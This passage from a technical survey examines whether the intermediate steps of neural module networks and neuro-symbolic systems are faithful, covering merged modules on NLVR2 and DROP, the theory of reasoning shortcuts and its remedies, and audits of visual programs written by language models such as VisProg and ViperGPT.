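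LXMERT processes the whole sentence, so its representation of "car" in "red car" may already contain information about "red". `find[car]` can then select only red cars, leaving nothing for `filter[red]` to remove, the same kind of merging as in the dogs example. To prevent this, the researchers computed each module's input from only the words that the module is supposed to use.

In one example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the image when it received the full sentence. The sentence mentioned eating, so the module was presumably selecting only llamas that were eating, and there weren't any. It selected the llamas correctly when the other words were hidden. Hiding the other words by itself raised F1 by only 0.05 and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, but it worked better when combined with pretraining.

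The network with both remedies made about one more mistake in every 40 sentences than the one with the flexible counter. That loss is small, but guessing would get half the answers right, so it amounts to about 12% of the network's margin over guessing. F1 more than quadrupled, though it reached only a little over half of the maximum score. Not every module improved, and the score for `relocate` fell from 0.27 with the flexible counter to 0.21 with both remedies.

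### The same problem in text

Subramanian and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on DROP, a dataset of questions about paragraphs of text, many of which require counting or comparing. In this version, `find[touchdown]` spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the paragraph. Experts marked the phrases that each module should pick out for 215 questions. The score, for which lower is better, is:

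```
score = - (sum over correct phrases of log(probability given to the phrase))
```

If a paragraph mentions two touchdowns and `find[touchdown]` gives each a probability of 0.5, the score is about 1.4. If the module has merged with the next step and gives 0.98 to the longer touchdown and 0.02 to the other, the score is about 3.9.

Training some of the modules further on automatically generated labels improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better). Answer quality also rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Making modules more faithful therefore doesn't always make a network less accurate.

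The choice of modules also mattered. Without modules for sorting and comparing, the program for "the longest touchdown" shrinks to `find[touchdown]`, and `find` has to pick out the longest one by itself. Networks without these modules scored 8.4, worse than the 6.5 above. Evidently, steps can merge because a module is too powerful or because the domain-specific language lacks an operation.

A module that is too powerful can still help with accuracy. In another comparison, the researchers removed `extract-answer`, a module that goes straight from the paragraph to an answer. The faithfulness score improved from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better), but the answer score fell from 63.5 to 60.8, probably because some questions need operations that the other modules don't provide.

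### New combinations of familiar steps

In three tests on NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues found that more faithful networks did no better on unfamiliar programs, even though a module that has learned its job should also be able to do it in a new program. The first test trained networks on short programs and tested them on long ones. The second trained them on programs with at most one `filter` and tested them on programs with two or more. The third trained them on programs that never combined `filter` with `with-relation` and tested them on programs that did. The network with the flexible counter, the least faithful of the three compared, tended to do best.

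The result on text was very different. The researchers trained a network on questions involving "maximum" and "greater than", then tested it on questions involving "minimum" and "less than". It scored 32.3 with ordinary training and 78.3 with extra training for its modules.

These results are hard to reconcile. The extra training gave the text network information that the other network never received, so the gain may not come from faithfulness itself. On images, even the most faithful network had modules that were often wrong, and it was less accurate to begin with. Any benefit from faithfulness could have been too small to make up for that. Still, the image results show that a better F1 does not guarantee better generalization.

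### Does the score measure faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness shouldn't rely on correct answers supplied by people. An explanation should describe a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and human labels reflect what the model should have done. Subramanian and colleagues use such labels, so their score can't fully distinguish an unfaithful module from one that attempts its intended step but makes visual errors.

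The scores varied widely by object. With the remedies in place, `find[dogs]` scored 0.71 on average, but `find` scored 0.22 for a roll of toilet paper and 0.05 for a safety pin. The network had probably seen few safety pins. If it counts the wrong boxes and bases its answer on that count, the trace is faithful but incorrect, like the earlier one that counted a cat as a dog. Some low scores may not reflect bad decisions, since it is hard to draw a box around water or grass.

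The simple counter is an even clearer case, because its count is the sum of the probabilities shown in the trace and a reader could reproduce it with a calculator. The counting step is faithful by design, but the network's F1 is only 0.28, so the score is better understood as a test of whether the modules' names match what they do. This match matters a great deal for readability, because most people will read `find[dogs]` and never look at the 36 probabilities.

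However, poor perception doesn't explain the main result. The networks with the flexible and simple counters had the same detector, pretrained LXMERT and training examples. Replacing the counter more than doubled F1 but lowered accuracy, and one would not expect accuracy to fall if the network had simply become better at recognizing objects. The gain from pretraining on GQA is more ambiguous, because the extra labels may have taught the modules to recognize more objects as well as to perform their intended functions.

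The size of the contrast also depends on the scoring rule. The researchers reported three alternatives:

| Scoring rule | Flexible counter | Graph counter with both remedies | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples (main result) | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Pool the boxes from all examples, then compute F1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over every use of a module, with each image counted separately | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
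| As in the main result, but penalize a selected box only if it misses every correct object | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The network with both remedies scores higher than the other network under every rule, but the ratio ranges from about 1.4 to more than four. Many of the boxes counted as wrong were near misses. Under the last rule, which does not penalize boxes that partly cover a correct object, the average precision of the network with both remedies rose from 0.42 to 0.71.

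### Has the finding held?

An earlier check by Mascharka and colleagues shows that merging isn't inevitable. They tested whether the center of each region highlighted in their masks fell on a correct object in 1,000 CLEVR images. Recall was 0.86 and precision was 0.41 before they dealt with stray background regions. Penalizing unnecessary highlights and using a finer grid raised recall to 0.99 and precision to 0.98, with no loss of accuracy.

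Even on CLEVR, an easy case, the modules' names no longer described what they did when the data changed. After training on one half of CLEVR-CoGenT, the network built by Mascharka and colleagues recognized shapes partly by their color, as NS-VQA did. It identified shapes correctly 90% of the time in familiar shape-color combinations but only 22% of the time in new ones. For example, its `Attention[cube]` module missed a cyan cube and partly highlighted a brown cylinder.

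The finding has held up on text. In *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) scored a newer network with the same DROP annotations and again found steps merging. For a question about the longest field goal, `find[field goal]` returned only the longest one. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2020 study, so this is not an independent replication.

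The remedy needs no labels for what a module should return. It pairs questions that share a step, such as "Who kicked the longest field goal?" and "What were the field goals?", and penalizes the network if `find[field goal]` gives different results for the two. The faithfulness score improved from 46.3 to 13.0 (lower is better), and the answer score rose from 70.3 to 73.5.

But consistency alone wasn't enough. In a smaller experiment, Gupta and colleagues used pairs only for questions about the longest item and the number of items. The faithfulness score improved only from 110.4 to 99.2, because the network could satisfy the requirement by returning the longest field goal for both questions in a pair. When they added pairs for questions about the shortest item, the score improved to 25.9. The answer score for counting questions rose to 58.8, from 36.2 without any pairs.

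Paired training also helped with unfamiliar programs. The answer score rose from 29.5 to 47.2 on questions that required new combinations of arithmetic steps, and from 55.6 to 62.3 on questions that required filtering before finding a maximum or minimum. The test sets were fairly small, but these gains are better evidence that faithful modules generalize than the earlier jump from 32.3 to 78.3, because the paired training did not specify what the modules should return.

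No later study seems to score every module in the same way on photographs, even though the necessary labels exist. Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023), in *Curriculum Learning for Compositional Visual Reasoning*, used GQA's annotations to train individual modules, but reported only accuracy and the amount of training required. In a follow-up, *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023), they also gave modules the correct output of the previous step early in training, then gradually withdrew this help. Accuracy was 63.2% with both kinds of guidance and 56.3% when they only trained the modules on the correct outputs. The guidance may also have made the steps more faithful, but the published results don't show by how much, because the paper illustrates the modules' behavior with only three examples.

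Some researchers have scored steps in networks that don't run a program. *AiR* (2020) divides GQA's programs into simple operations and marks the image regions that matter for each, so that researchers can compare these regions with a network's attention. In an extended version, *Attention in Reasoning* (2022), training a network's attention at every step improved both the attention and the answers. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) reports that, among newer models that write out their reasoning, those with more correct answers generally have better intermediate steps too. The pattern on NLVR2 was the opposite, but these newer models have no named modules whose work could merge. Other checks, such as those by Hou and colleagues, test only whether an image crop contains the right object.

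In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) tested whole answers instead of steps. They ran each GQA question three times, with all the objects in the image, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. They counted an answer as well grounded if it stayed the same with only the relevant objects and changed with only the irrelevant ones.

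| Network | Design | Accuracy | Well-grounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | Unnamed steps | 60.2% | 22.6% |
| MCAN | No explicit steps | 66.2% | 26.4% |
| MMN | Program run by neural modules | 68.5% | 28.2% |
| DFOL | Program run by probabilistic logic | 55.8% | 30.2% |
| VLR | Symbolic program, designed for good grounding | 57.3% | 36.2% |

All the scores are low, though the test is strict and depends on GQA's annotations. If a question is about the color of a soccer player's jersey, for example, removing that player may leave teammates in the same jersey, so the answer won't change. The three systems with programs score highest, but MMN is less than two points ahead of MCAN, a small advantage for a network whose modules were trained directly. According to *Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2019), MMN's modules learn from the boxes that each step should return,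 which come from running the program on a correct description of the scene. VLR does better, but Reich and colleagues built it themselves with this goal in mind.

When the test questions differed from the training questions, MMN's answers were more often correct if they were well grounded. It gave 1.21 correct answers for every wrong one among its well-grounded answers, and 0.57 among the rest. This doesn't show that better grounding would have prevented the errors, because easier questions may be more likely to produce answers that are both correct and well grounded.

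## Why right answers do not fix what a program's words mean

In module networks, `find` can learn to do what `filter` is supposed to do while the answers stay right. More training examples often can't correct this, even in principle, because several ways of assigning meanings to a program's words produce exactly the same answers.

### Two objects and two words

Suppose every scene contains two objects, each of them red or blue, and a fixed program tests whether their colors match:

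```
equal(color(object_1), color(object_2))
```

A neural recognizer looks at one object at a time and outputs the symbol `red` or `blue`. It learns only from images and correct answers, and nobody tells it the color of any object. It could assign symbols to colors in four ways:

| Recognizer's symbols | Two red objects | Two blue objects | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| `red` for red, `blue` for blue | yes | yes | no |
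| `blue` for red, `red` for blue | yes | yes | no |
| `red` for everything | yes | yes | yes |
| `blue` for everything | yes | yes | yes |

The last two mappings give the wrong answer for mixed pairs, so training can rule them out. The swapped mapping fits every answer as well as the correct one does, and training on more scenes would not change that. Given two red objects, the swapped system lists two blue ones, finds that they match, and answers "yes". The answer is right and the trace is faithful to the computation, but both colors in the trace are wrong.

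A second question can distinguish the two mappings. If training also includes "Is there a red object?", the swapped system wrongly answers "no" for two red objects, so it scores lower than the correct one. The training scenes must include pairs of the same color, because both mappings give "yes" when one object is red and the other is blue.

### The formal definition

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call a mapping like the swapped one a reasoning shortcut. They study systems in which a neural network turns an image *x* into symbols *c*, and known rules turn the symbols into an answer *y*. One such system, DeepProbLog, adds up the probability of every combination of symbols that leads to the answer:

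```
p(y | x) = sum over c of p(y | c) * p(c | x)
```

For the color program, `p(y | c)` is 1 if the program returns *y* when it runs on the symbols *c*, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the recognizer, `p(c | x)`, to maximize the log-likelihood, which is the average of `log p(y | x)` over the training examples. A reasoning shortcut is a recognizer that meets two conditions:

```
log-likelihood of p(C | X) = the highest that any available recognizer can reach
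p(C | X) ≠ the true distribution of the concepts given the image
```

The first condition separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. A recognizer that mislabels objects in shadow gets some answers wrong, so further training can correct it. A shortcut produces no wrong answers in training, so there is no error to correct.

The main example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the car's recognizer labels pedestrians as red lights, the car will still stop at all the right times. But its explanation for stopping at a pedestrian would cite a red light that isn't there. If engineers moved the same recognizer to an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive on toward the pedestrian.

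Latent programs are supposed to help people who read the trace or reuse the modules. A shortcut harms these people, though not someone who only wants accurate decisions on the familiar task.

### When shortcuts arise

We can count the possible shortcuts by listing every mapping from true concepts to symbols that the recognizer could learn, then keeping those for which the program gives the right answer on every training scene. One of these mappings is correct, and the rest are shortcuts. The number of shortcuts depends on the program, the training scenes, the training objective and the design of the recognizer.

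If each answer a program gives could come from only one combination of symbols, a model can't take the shortcut of getting answers right while misreading the symbols. Yes-or-no questions rarely come close to meeting this condition. "How many red objects are there?" comes closer in the two-color world, because swapping the colors changes a count of two to zero. But if some objects are green, the question can't separate blue from green, since neither adds to the count.

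Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three kinds of system to add two handwritten digits, using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. One system learned to add correctly while misreading almost every digit, scoring 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits.

Complete training data does not always prevent shortcuts. In another experiment, the task was to tell whether three bits contained an odd number of ones, and the training data covered every combination. The researchers ran each of the three kinds of system until they had 30 runs with nearly perfect likelihood, and all 90 runs had learned a shortcut. When they trained the systems to add digits with every pair included, between 83% and 100% of the runs learned a shortcut.

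**The recognizer.** In those experiments the network read the whole input at once, which gave it more ways to go wrong. In the two-color example, a recognizer that reads the whole scene could give two red objects the symbols for two blue ones while labeling two blue objects correctly. Sixteen mappings then fit every answer, of which 15 are shortcuts. When Marconato, Vergari and colleagues made the systems process each bit or digit separately, none of the runs learned a shortcut on either task. (Separate reading doesn't always work so well. It leaves the swap in the two-color example, and the systems trained on 16 pairs of digits already used it.)

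Training can also reward things other than right answers, such as matching a few labels or redrawing the image. These extra rewards are among the remedies below.

The theory shows that shortcuts are possible, not that every system learns one. NS-CL learned from answers alone and still labeled objects almost perfectly. CLEVR's questions probably explain much of this. The answer "red" to "What color is the cube?" acts as a color label for one object, and NS-CL processes each object separately. A dataset with only yes-or-no questions would have given it much weaker guidance.

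Concepts are harder to recognize in photographs. On BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on choosing actions but 39.4 on recognizing the concepts behind them. A recognizer trained directly on concept labels reached only 60.3, so part of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of the images. The gap of about 21 points between the two concept scores is better evidence of shortcuts.

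The problem is worse if the network also learns the rules. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues describe "joint" shortcuts, in which wrong symbols and wrong rules together produce right answers. These can vastly outnumber ordinary shortcuts, and correct concept labels don't guarantee correct rules. Module networks with a learned counter seem closer to this case than to the two-color example, because the counter can compensate for whatever `find` does.

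Systems such as VisProg call existing vision models, so their words get their meanings from those models' earlier training on huge numbers of captioned images. The theory doesn't apply to them directly, because they don't learn these meanings from a program's answers. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues expect the earlier training to prevent many shortcuts, but they cite evidence that such models fail to identify some basic visual concepts.

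### What each remedy can guarantee

Simple formulas give the number of mappings that survive when the recognizer reads the whole scene. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, derive them for training data that covers every combination. If *S* combinations of symbols lead to an answer, and people have labeled *n* of them, the answer contributes one of these factors:

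```
answers alone:                S^S
with reconstruction:          S!
with labels:                  S^(S - n)
with both:                    (S - n)!
```

Multiplying the factors for all the answers gives the total number of possible mappings. In the two-color example, two combinations lead to "yes" and two to "no", so 2² × 2² = 16 mappings fit the answers. The table compares this count with the count for a recognizer that reads one object at a time. A count of 1 means that only the correct mapping is left.

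| Training information | One object at a time | Whole scene at once |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the colors match | 2 | 16 |
| The same, plus reconstruction of the image | 2 | 4 |
| The same, plus "Is there a red object?" | 1 | 4 |
| The same, plus color labels for one of the four combinations | 1 | 8 |
| The same, plus labels for one matching and one mixed combination | 1 | 4 |
| The same, plus those two labels and reconstruction | 1 | 1 |
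| The same, plus labels for all four combinations | 1 | 1 |

**Concept labels** offer the strongest guarantee, because labeling every combination of concepts rules out every mapping except the correct one. Ten objects with eight possible colors each have more than a billion combinations, but a recognizer that processes each object separately needs only examples of the eight colors. On the driving scenes, labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 and lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2.

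Training on more tasks helps fix what the words mean because a mapping has to fit all the tasks at once. In one experiment, systems trained only on sums of digits scored about zero on recognizing the digits, and those trained only on products scored between 38 and 78. Systems trained on both scored at least 98.

However, it is easy to choose the wrong tasks. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues consider a recognizer trained on only two pairs of digits, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. They mistakenly state that the sum and product together leave only the correct mapping. The recognizer could read every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4, swap 2 and 3 in the same way, and still get all four answers right, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on order.

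**Reconstruction** requires the symbols to contain enough information to redraw the image. It can stop a system from giving two different things the same symbol, but the system can still swap their symbols, because a learned decoder can draw red whenever it receives `blue`. In the three-bit example, reconstruction cuts the number of mappings from 65,536 to 576, of which 575 are shortcuts. When Marconato, Teso and Passerini trained a network on this task with reconstruction, it learned one of these shortcuts.

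Even the guarantee against merging depends on nearly perfect reconstruction, which is difficult for street scenes. It also requires the network to separate the concept from style, such as handwriting.

Combining methods often works better than using one alone. On the 16 pairs of digits, neither reconstruction nor labels alone raised any system's digit score above 22. Using both, along with a term that encourages the network to use all its symbols, raised the scores to 96.2, 47.2 and 98.5. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar combination for scenes of objects. Its network learns by reconstructing the scene and from labels for as little as 1% of the concepts, then passes its symbols to a separate program that searches for rules.

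How a system connects symbols to rules can also matter. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) gives the rule "if the image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6". A network can satisfy this rule without learning what a 6 looks like, by never labeling a rotated image as a 9. Linking each network output to exactly one logical statement reduced such failures in the paper's digit experiments, but this empirical result is not guaranteed to hold for other tasks.

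**Uncertainty estimates** don't remove the shortcuts but can help people detect them. One method, bears, trains five to ten recognizers that fit the answers in different ways and averages their outputs. If some label an object `red` and others `blue`, the average shows that the answers don't determine its color. People can then label the most uncertain concepts first.

An ordinary recognizer usually gives no such warning. For a mixed pair, the training answers support "red and blue" and "blue and red" equally, so a calibrated system would give each 50%. But if the recognizer treats the objects as independent, giving each a 50% chance of being red puts 25% on each of the four combinations, and half the probability goes to the wrong answer, "the colors match". Training penalizes this, which pushes the recognizer toward high confidence in one mapping. A probability of 0.97 next to a word in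 a trace is therefore no evidence that the word has its usual meaning.

### Checking a task before training

The mistake about sums and products is a reason to leave the check to a computer. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes an algorithm that takes the rules and the intended mapping and searches for any other mapping that satisfies the rules.

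Checking only for swapped pairs of symbols can miss other changes of meaning that still satisfy the rules. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each object's number to be one more than the previous object's, with 0 following 2. Exchanging the meanings of any two symbols breaks the rules, but shifting all three by one doesn't.

The researchers proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class coNP. No algorithm can therefore solve every case efficiently unless P equals NP. A single wrong mapping that satisfies the rules proves that a shortcut exists, and a computer can check it quickly. Nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every task without shortcuts. Counting the shortcuts is generally even harder.

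They also proved that finding a minimal repair is NP-hard. A minimal repair is the smallest set of additions that removes every shortcut, chosen from a given list in which each addition fixes the meaning of one or more symbols. Again, no efficient method works for all cases unless P equals NP.

These are worst-case results. On eight benchmark tasks, the checks took about half a second or less. Repair was less predictable. A version of the color-matching task that used handwritten zeros and ones had one shortcut, and fixing one symbol removed it. A task with CLEVR-like scenes had 5,759 shortcuts even when the algorithm required every symbol to have a different meaning. Without that requirement, one repair method failed, while another, which chose additions at random, succeeded in 80% of runs with about seven additions.

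The CLEVR-like figure probably overstates the danger, because Takemura and colleagues used only a handful of artificial examples for the tasks without digits, and a full training set could rule out many more mappings. The check also requires a complete list of concepts and explicit rules, which researchers rarely have for photographs. Finally, it tests the task rather than the trained model, which can avoid a shortcut that the task allows or recognize objects badly on a task that allows none.

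### Many programs for one image

A scene program has to match a whole image, which contains far more information than a yes-or-no answer. The executor can also fix the meanings of its basic commands. If a person wrote the renderer so that `circle` draws a circle, a system that used the word for squares would produce the wrong picture. A learned renderer doesn't fix meanings in this way, because the system could swap the two words and still draw everything correctly. Learned modules in question programs don't fix them either.

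But even a fixed renderer doesn't determine how the program organizes the picture. If programs A and B draw exactly the same image, they have the same likelihood, and Bayes' rule reduces to:

```
p(A | image) / p(B | image) = p(A) / p(B)
```

Both programs explain the image equally well, so only the prior can favor one over the other, as it did with the loop and the list for the dot grid.

Two programs that draw the same picture can produce different pictures after an edit. Suppose a circle covers one corner of a square. Program A draws a complete square and puts the circle on top. Program B draws a square with a corner missing and fits the circle into the gap. The pixels are the same until someone moves the circle, which reveals a corner in A and a gap in B. Most people would expect the corner, and a prior that favors short programs would probably give A a higher probability. That is a reasonable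 guess based on squares in general, but this picture contains no evidence about what is behind the circle.

More images can help in the same way as more questions. A second picture with the circle elsewhere would rule out one of the programs, and Jones and colleagues' templates draw on several images for a similar reason. But some other program will always fit any finite set of images, such as one that simply stores them all. A perfect pixel match is strong evidence that a program describes how a scene looks, but much weaker evidence that it describes the scene's hidden parts or the process that produced the scene. The invented data in chart programs is a practical example of this problem.

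Researchers have worked out the theory of reasoning shortcuts for systems that predict answers. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues conjecture that shortcuts may also affect neuro-symbolic models that generate images, unless reconstruction happens to prevent them.

### What a faithful program leaves unexplained

Even if every word in a program has its intended meaning and the trace records exactly what the executor did, the trace shows only how the system combined its modules' outputs, not how each module produced them. A detector could label a box "dog" because of the animal's ears or because of the leash beside it, and the trace would be the same.

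*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) describes a system in which a VLM identifies the concepts in an image and a logical circuit applies explicit rules to them exactly. A person can verify every step in the circuit, but the VLM's judgments enter it as yes-or-no values without reasons.

Using smaller modules changes where a neural network turns pixels into symbols, but it cannot remove that step. Someone could replace `find[dogs]` with a program that looks for ears, a tail and four legs, but then `find[ears]` would need an explanation.

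The trace also doesn't show why the system produced this program. With search methods, a person can partly answer that by inspecting the scoring rule and seeing, for example, that the chosen program was the shortest one that fit. A neural parser or language model has no such rule to inspect. If it leaves out a condition that the user asked for, a reader can see the omission in the program but not what caused it. Other omissions come from gaps in the domain-specific language.

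Defenders of latent programs can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful. A mechanic who traces a fault to the fuel pump has made progress without knowing why the pump failed. Yi and colleagues' repair of NS-VQA's shape recognizer supports this reply.

The reply is a good defense of the weaker claim that programs give people more places to check, and it holds even for some reasoning shortcuts. People can't tell from accuracy that a system has swapped red and blue, but they can by comparing one line of the trace with the image. A network that maps pixels directly to an answer has no trace to check.

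Checking a program's intermediate results has three limits. First, the results must be something a person can check, such as a box or a color, unlike IEP's stacks of grids. Second, someone has to inspect them, and people have little reason to when the answers are right. Inspecting one scene is enough to expose a color swap that affects every object, but a recognizer that reads whole scenes may label that scene correctly and others wrongly. Third, the first wrong value in a trace may not come from the module that needs repair. If `find` has learned to do the work of `filter`, the fault may lie in a counter several steps later that made this possible.

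Locating an error also doesn't identify its cause. To make that repair, Yi and colleagues had to realize that the recognizer was using color. They could infer this because they knew how the dataset was built. With an unfamiliar dataset, a person might need a heat map of the faulty module, or further experiments on it, to find the cause.

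## Audits of programs written by language models

In VisProg and ViperGPT (2023), a language model writes the program and existing vision models carry it out. Neither system trains its modules on answers, so training can't merge their steps as it can in module networks.

The language model may still write a program that doesn't match the user's question, or a vision model may misread the image. The program may also rely on one opaque model for nearly the whole task, in which case reading the program explains very little.

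### Code that calls vision models

For VisProg, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for 31 questions by hand and put about 20 of them at a time in the prompt for the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 then receives a new question and writes a program in the same style. It never receives the image, so the program can't be a justification for an answer GPT-3 had already read off the image. But the program also has to rely on guesses about what the image might contain.

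One of the hand-written examples answers the question "Is the vehicle in the top of the image?" In slightly shorter notation it is:

```
BOX0    = Loc(IMAGE, 'TOP')
IMAGE0  = Crop(IMAGE, BOX0)
BOX1    = Loc(IMAGE0, 'vehicle')
ANSWER0 = Count(BOX1)
ANSWER1 = Eval('yes' if ANSWER0 > 0 else 'no')
RESULT  = ANSWER1
```

Suppose the photograph shows one van, mostly in the lower half, with its roof just above the middle:

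| Line | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `BOX0` | `Loc` returns the region that `TOP` stands for | A box around the upper half |
| `IMAGE0` | `Crop` cuts out that region | The upper half, as a new image |
| `BOX1` | An object detector looks for vehicles in the new image | One box, around the van's roof |
| `ANSWER0` | `Count` counts the boxes | 1 |
| `ANSWER1` | Ordinary Python code turns the count into a word | "yes" |
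| `RESULT` | The executor returns the word | "yes" |

Only the search for vehicles needs a neural network. The program counts any vehicle that reaches into the upper half, so a person who disagrees with the answer can see where it came from. A different program could compare the center of the van with the center of the image and answer "no". Because the question is vague, each program has to choose an interpretation, which a reader can see in the code. A VQA model would also have to choose one, but nobody could tell which it chose.

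Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, describe how ViperGPT works before they test it. Its language model receives documentation for a set of Python functions and writes ordinary Python. For "How many black cats are in the image?" the core of a program might be:

```
cats = image.find('cat')
black_cats = [c for c in cats if c.verify_property('cat', 'black')]
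return len(black_cats)
```

`find` runs an object detector, and `verify_property` uses a network that scores how well part of the image matches a piece of text. Python does the filtering and counting. Another function, `simple_query`, sends a question in ordinary language to BLIP-2, a VLM that can answer questions about images by itself.

### Reading the trace and rewording the request

VisProg displays its trace as a "visual rationale". Each module summarizes its inputs and output as a piece of a web page, and the executor joins the pieces in order. For the van, a user would see the upper half of the photograph, the box around the roof, the number 1 and the word "yes". The display is faithful at the level of program steps, because it shows the values that the program passed from one step to the next.

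VisProg can run five programs per question, each written from a different set of examples, and take the most common answer. This voting gave its best score on GQA, 50.5%, but the trace of any one program then explains only one of the five votes.

Gupta and Kembhavi also tested whether the rationale helps to correct errors. In one task, the system tags objects whose names it has to look up, such as the main characters of a television show. In another, it edits photographs. After inspecting the rationales for particular failures, they reworded the instructions and ran the system again:

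| Task | Original instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging: object found and named correctly (F1) | 63.7 | 75.7 |
| Tagging: object found (F1) | 80.6 | 84.9 |
| Photo editing: correct edits | 59.8% | 66.4% |

Anyone who saw the trace would think of some of the changes. If the detector had searched for an "item", the user could ask for a "kitchen appliance" instead. If GPT-3 had given the wrong name for the CEO of IBM, the user could ask for the "most recent" CEO. But an ordinary user would need help to think of another change, which was to call a table "table-merged", a category name that the segmentation model uses.

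The successful changes are evidence of correctability, but weaker evidence than they seem. The editing gain was seven more successes in 107 attempts. The new instructions addressed failures on the same images used for scoring, so the scores don't show that the wording would help on other images. Gupta and Kembhavi describe no comparison group that reworded failed instructions without seeing the rationale, and people often improve a request just by trying again.

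### Right answers from wrong programs

Like the earlier system IEP, systems that use language models to write programs can reach right answers with wrong programs. In *ViUniT*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that 33% of the visual programs that answered correctly were themselves incorrect.

GQA includes the question, "Are there any guys to the right of the brown horse?" A program that ignored the horse and searched for men anywhere in the picture would still correctly answer "no" if there were none. Its trace would be faithful, and every module might have worked correctly, but the program would be answering a different question.

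*Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* (2024), a longer version of the same work, describes how two people with at least three years of Python experience audited 100 programs that had answered GQA questions correctly. They gave a program 0 if its code fully answered the question, 1 if it answered the question but had some issues, 2 if it didn't answer the question correctly, and 3 if it was unrelated to the question. They judged the code against the question, so a program would not get a worse grade because a detector missed a horse.

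The published figures conflict. The introduction to the longer version reports that only 33% of the programs were correct, which is the opposite of the abstract. But it also gives the programs that needed major rewriting as 70% of the incorrect ones and 23% of the total. Both percentages can be right only if about 33% of the programs were incorrect, so the abstract is probably right. A results table lists 77% as "fully correct", but its cutoff includes programs with a grade of 1. Most likely, about a third of the programs had some fault and about a quarter had a serious one.

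The graders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.24 on the four grades and 0.59 when the grades were reduced to two categories. This is a rather discouraging result for the readability of code, which is supposed to be easy to check.

An example program that the researchers gave to the language model shows how such disagreements could arise. To decide whether a vehicle is in the top half of the image, the program tests whether the vehicle's vertical coordinate is larger than that of the image's center. But the documentation in the same prompt puts zero at the top left corner, so larger values would be lower in the image. Either the example or the documentation is wrong, and someone who reads only the program can't tell whether it checks the top half or the bottom half.

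**Generated images as tests.** Programmers normally check code with unit tests, which run it on inputs whose correct outputs they already know. An earlier system, *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024), applied a limited form of this to visual programs. It had a language model write tests of whether the answer had the right type and format and made sense for the question. Such a test can reject "seven" as an answer to a question about color, but not "red" when the program looked at the wrong car.

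Panagopoulou and colleagues test programs on new pictures instead. A language model reads the question and writes descriptions of possible images, each with the answer that would be correct for it. For the horse question, one might be "a man standing to the left of a brown horse", with the answer "no". The system picks five descriptions, covering as many of the possible answers as it can and then favoring variety, and an image generator draws them. Each candidate program runs on all five images:

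```
score = average over the tests of:
           1 if the program's answer matches the expected one
           0 if it doesn't
        -0.1 if the program crashes
```

The program that ignores the horse would answer "yes" to the man on the left and lose a point. A program that passed three tests and crashed on the other two would score (3 - 0.2) / 5, or 0.56. The system generates five programs for each question and uses the highest-scoring one. When the system had several programs and enough tests, it did better if the language model wrote the tests from the question alone, without seeing the program.

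The tests are unreliable. Three people checked 300 of them, and by majority vote 75% had the right answer for the picture. The most common problem was that the image generator had left out an object. For GQA questions only 68% were right, so even a flawless program would pass only about 68% of its tests on average. A program can also fail because the detector misses something in a generated picture, so a low score doesn't show whether the program's logic or the detector is at fault.

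Panagopoulou and colleagues report that their method reduced the number of programs that were right for the wrong reasons by 40%. This seems to be the drop in programs that were not "fully correct", from 23 in 100 to 14 in 100, which is a 39% reduction. If the two sets of programs are independent samples, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The change in the type of error is a bit more reassuring. The most common fault was incorrect logic without the tests and a missing safeguard with them, such as taking the first item on a list without checking that the list isn't empty.

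Choosing programs by their test scores raised accuracy on GQA from 36.0% to 49.3% when CodeLlama-7B, a small language model, wrote the code. But much of that gain came from avoiding crashes. When the system passed the question to BLIP-2 after a crash, a single program scored 44.8%, the most common answer from five programs scored 49.1%, and choosing by test score still gave 49.3%. For this model and dataset, the tests therefore improved accuracy by only 0.2 points over voting. They may be mainly useful for selecting better programs, since accuracy doesn't measure program quality.

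CodeLlama-7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so the 33% figure is weak evidence of how often today's language models write faulty programs. It does show that many faulty programs can go unnoticed when only accuracy is measured.

### When one model does most of the work

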